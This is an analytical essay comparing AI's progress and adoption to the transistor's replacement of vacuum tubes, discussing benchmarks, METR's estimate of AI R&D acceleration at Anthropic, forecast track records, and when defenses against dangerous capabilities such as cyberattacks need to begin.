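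AI improves rapidly on tasks where a program can check the result. Vals AI, which tests AI models, gives agents one graphics processor and 24 hours to write a program that compresses a body of text as tightly as possible. Claude Fable 5.1 produced files 9 percent larger than those of a strong existing program. Its successor, Fable 5.2, came within 0.6 percent, at a cost of $443. The newest models did less well on a looser task, a set of 25 machine-learning research challenges in which agents had to devise their own experiments and measures. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that all five models fell short of the target in November. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met its employee standard that month either.

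The first users are the AI companies themselves. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, writes that the vast majority of people he meets at the leading companies now write code entirely through AI systems. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, and that Anthropic says humans make a single-digit percentage of decisions about direction. These companies also sell the product, so their enthusiasm is weaker evidence than a hearing-aid maker's order for transistors. In May, METR (2026) criticized the small sample, coarse questions and framing of Anthropic's survey on how its staff used one model.

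Agents can try far more variations than any team a lab could hire. But the number of useful experiments also depends on how many chips are free to run them, so a thousand agents sharing one chip are little better than ten. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists computing and data from real-world experiments as possible bottlenecks, and points out that others may stay hidden until progress reaches them.

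Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) questions how well benchmark results transfer to real work. He compared the time horizons that benchmark scores imply with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap comes from the design of METR's original tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically graded, which real research tasks seldom are.

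Yet METR's conclusion that same autumn seems to contradict all this. It estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). It attributed most of the speedup to AI doing research work. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026), so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

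Both findings can be true. If AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes about 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast, so taking over half the work doubles the speed. An agent that fails every test of doing research alone could do that half, just as a single transistor improved a hearing aid that still had two tubes. The remaining failures matter because going from two times as fast to ten means taking over 90 percent of the work, including the parts that need judgment.

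My reading of the five answers would therefore differ from the headline score of 15 percent.

The rate of improvement and the use inside AI companies both suggest a large effect. Full automation depends on whether these gains transfer to tasks that require judgment, which is still unproven.

### Where the comparison with the transistor breaks

People can use AI to work faster, whereas vacuum tubes could not be improved by using transistors. The incumbent therefore often improves along with the challenger, and the two together may beat either alone for years. People are also less uniform than tubes. In Humanity's First Exam, a single person answered 90.8 percent of the basic questions correctly, but four different people all answered correctly on only 63 percent of them. The best five models answered 94 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on all four tries. The comparison is rough, because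 the people had no tools and the researchers kept only questions that had made some model fail. Still, it suggests that critics of an AI's reliability should ask how reliable the incumbent is.

Software also spreads faster than transistors did, as Google's switch to neural translation showed, so observers have less time to change their minds. Competitors soon follow. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in cybersecurity the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less.

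AI benchmarks also become less useful as systems improve. A decibel meant the same in 1949 and 1959, but benchmark scores can't rise past 100 percent and often stop rising earlier. Clark notes that about 6 percent of the labels in one well-known set of test images are wrong or ambiguous, so a score near 94 percent may be as high as a perfect system could get. METR's tests ran into the same problem in early 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, predicted in January that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she reported that a model released in February had already reached about 12 hours. The test contained so few long tasks that the true figure could be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours.

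A score can also understate what a model can do. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test in which the standard software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed older material instead of cutting it off, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. Similarly, a transistor in 1948 performed badly in a circuit built for a tube.

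### How fast people will adopt it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI's effects will be slow in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. They argue that adoption is the slowest stage because organizations have to change their procedures, rules and training, especially where mistakes can be fatal. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did once factory owners rearranged their machines. In *The bigger story*, the novelist Sloan (2026) draws the same lesson from the vacuum tube, which engineers kept refining for decades, and expects AI to follow a similar course.

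The other side points to 18 months of forecasts, which Todd scored in October 2026. He found that almost everyone had expected too little. He had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had $100 billion by July.

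Some of the people who expect the fastest change have graded their own predictions. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI research becoming fully automatic and leading to superintelligence within about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the final stage would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in computing and staff to delay it further, before counting any speedup from AI research.

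The two sides were mostly right about different things. Todd was surprised by what models can do and what customers pay. He and most other forecasters also predicted no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and in October he judged that there had been none. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect that result. At the end of 2025, AI helped with 5.7 percent of work tasks, which is a small share but more than the 4 percent that most forecasters had predicted.

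The remaining disagreement is about AI research itself. The argument from slow adoption is strong for hospitals and courts, where an institution has to approve every change, but weak for AI companies, which can use their own models immediately without anyone's permission. If research agents improve enough to speed up progress on methods several times over, adoption elsewhere could stay slow for years while unadopted capabilities grow enormously. If judgment proves a lasting bottleneck, as Kapoor's group suspects it may, progress will look more like that of the vacuum tube.

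### When the capability is dangerous

An ordinary buyer loses little by waiting. A hearing-aid maker who ignored transistors until 1953 could still buy them in 1954. Waiting is riskier when a capability could do great harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, because the first convincing evidence of the capability may be a case of that harm.

Reliability also matters much less to an attacker who can try again, because one success is enough. An AI that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts has a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. In Humanity's First Exam, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was right on all 16 tries for only 18.6 percent of question groups but right at least once for 98.8 percent. A hospital should care about the lower figure and a security agency about the higher one. The 5 percent calculation assumes that failed attempts take little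 effort and go unnoticed. If each failure alerts the defenders, reliability matters again, so defenders have good reason to invest in detecting failed attempts.

High cost protects against dangerous uses only briefly. A dangerous task that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $5,900 in two if the 13-fold yearly decline applied to it. Once an open-weight model can do the task, no company can withdraw the model.

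At the end of his AI Impacts essay, Korzekwa drew a similar conclusion from his historical cases. He expected more valuable or dangerous AI systems to replace poor early ones very quickly. He allowed for an exception like the atomic bomb, where a project costing billions of dollars could make even the first version a major global risk. The leading AI companies now spend billions of dollars as well.

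Anyone who has to prepare a defense therefore needs to act well before the capability is good. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at level D, doubles every d months, and takes T months to defend against. Work on the defense has to begin when the capability reaches

D × 2^(−T/d)

With METR's original doubling time of four months, work on a defense that takes a year has to start when AI reaches one eighth of the dangerous level. If the danger begins when AI can complete 40-hour tasks, work has to start when it can complete 5-hour tasks. If the doubling time shrinks to two months, the starting point drops to one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level, or tasks of less than 40 minutes. An error in the estimated speed therefore matters more than an error in the estimated level. Speed is also hard to measure in time, because acceleration in model capabilities is "intrinsically a lagging metric"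 (METR, 2026) that appears only after a model has the capabilities.

Testers can gain some time by measuring dangerous capabilities differently from useful ones. They can let the model keep its reasoning, give it the best available tools, allow many attempts, and report the best result alongside the average. A low score from a single attempt with poor tools is weak evidence of safety.

Preparing for every new capability would be wasteful, because most weak first versions never matter. If one in ten leads to a $1 billion loss, and a defense would prevent half of that loss, the defense is worth up to $50 million. A $1 million testing program is therefore easy to justify at the first weak demonstration, but a $200 million defense makes sense only when the chance of danger passes 40 percent. The answers to the other four questions can show when that chance is rising, if someone outside the company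 can see them. Much of the evidence about AI research at Anthropic is still redacted.
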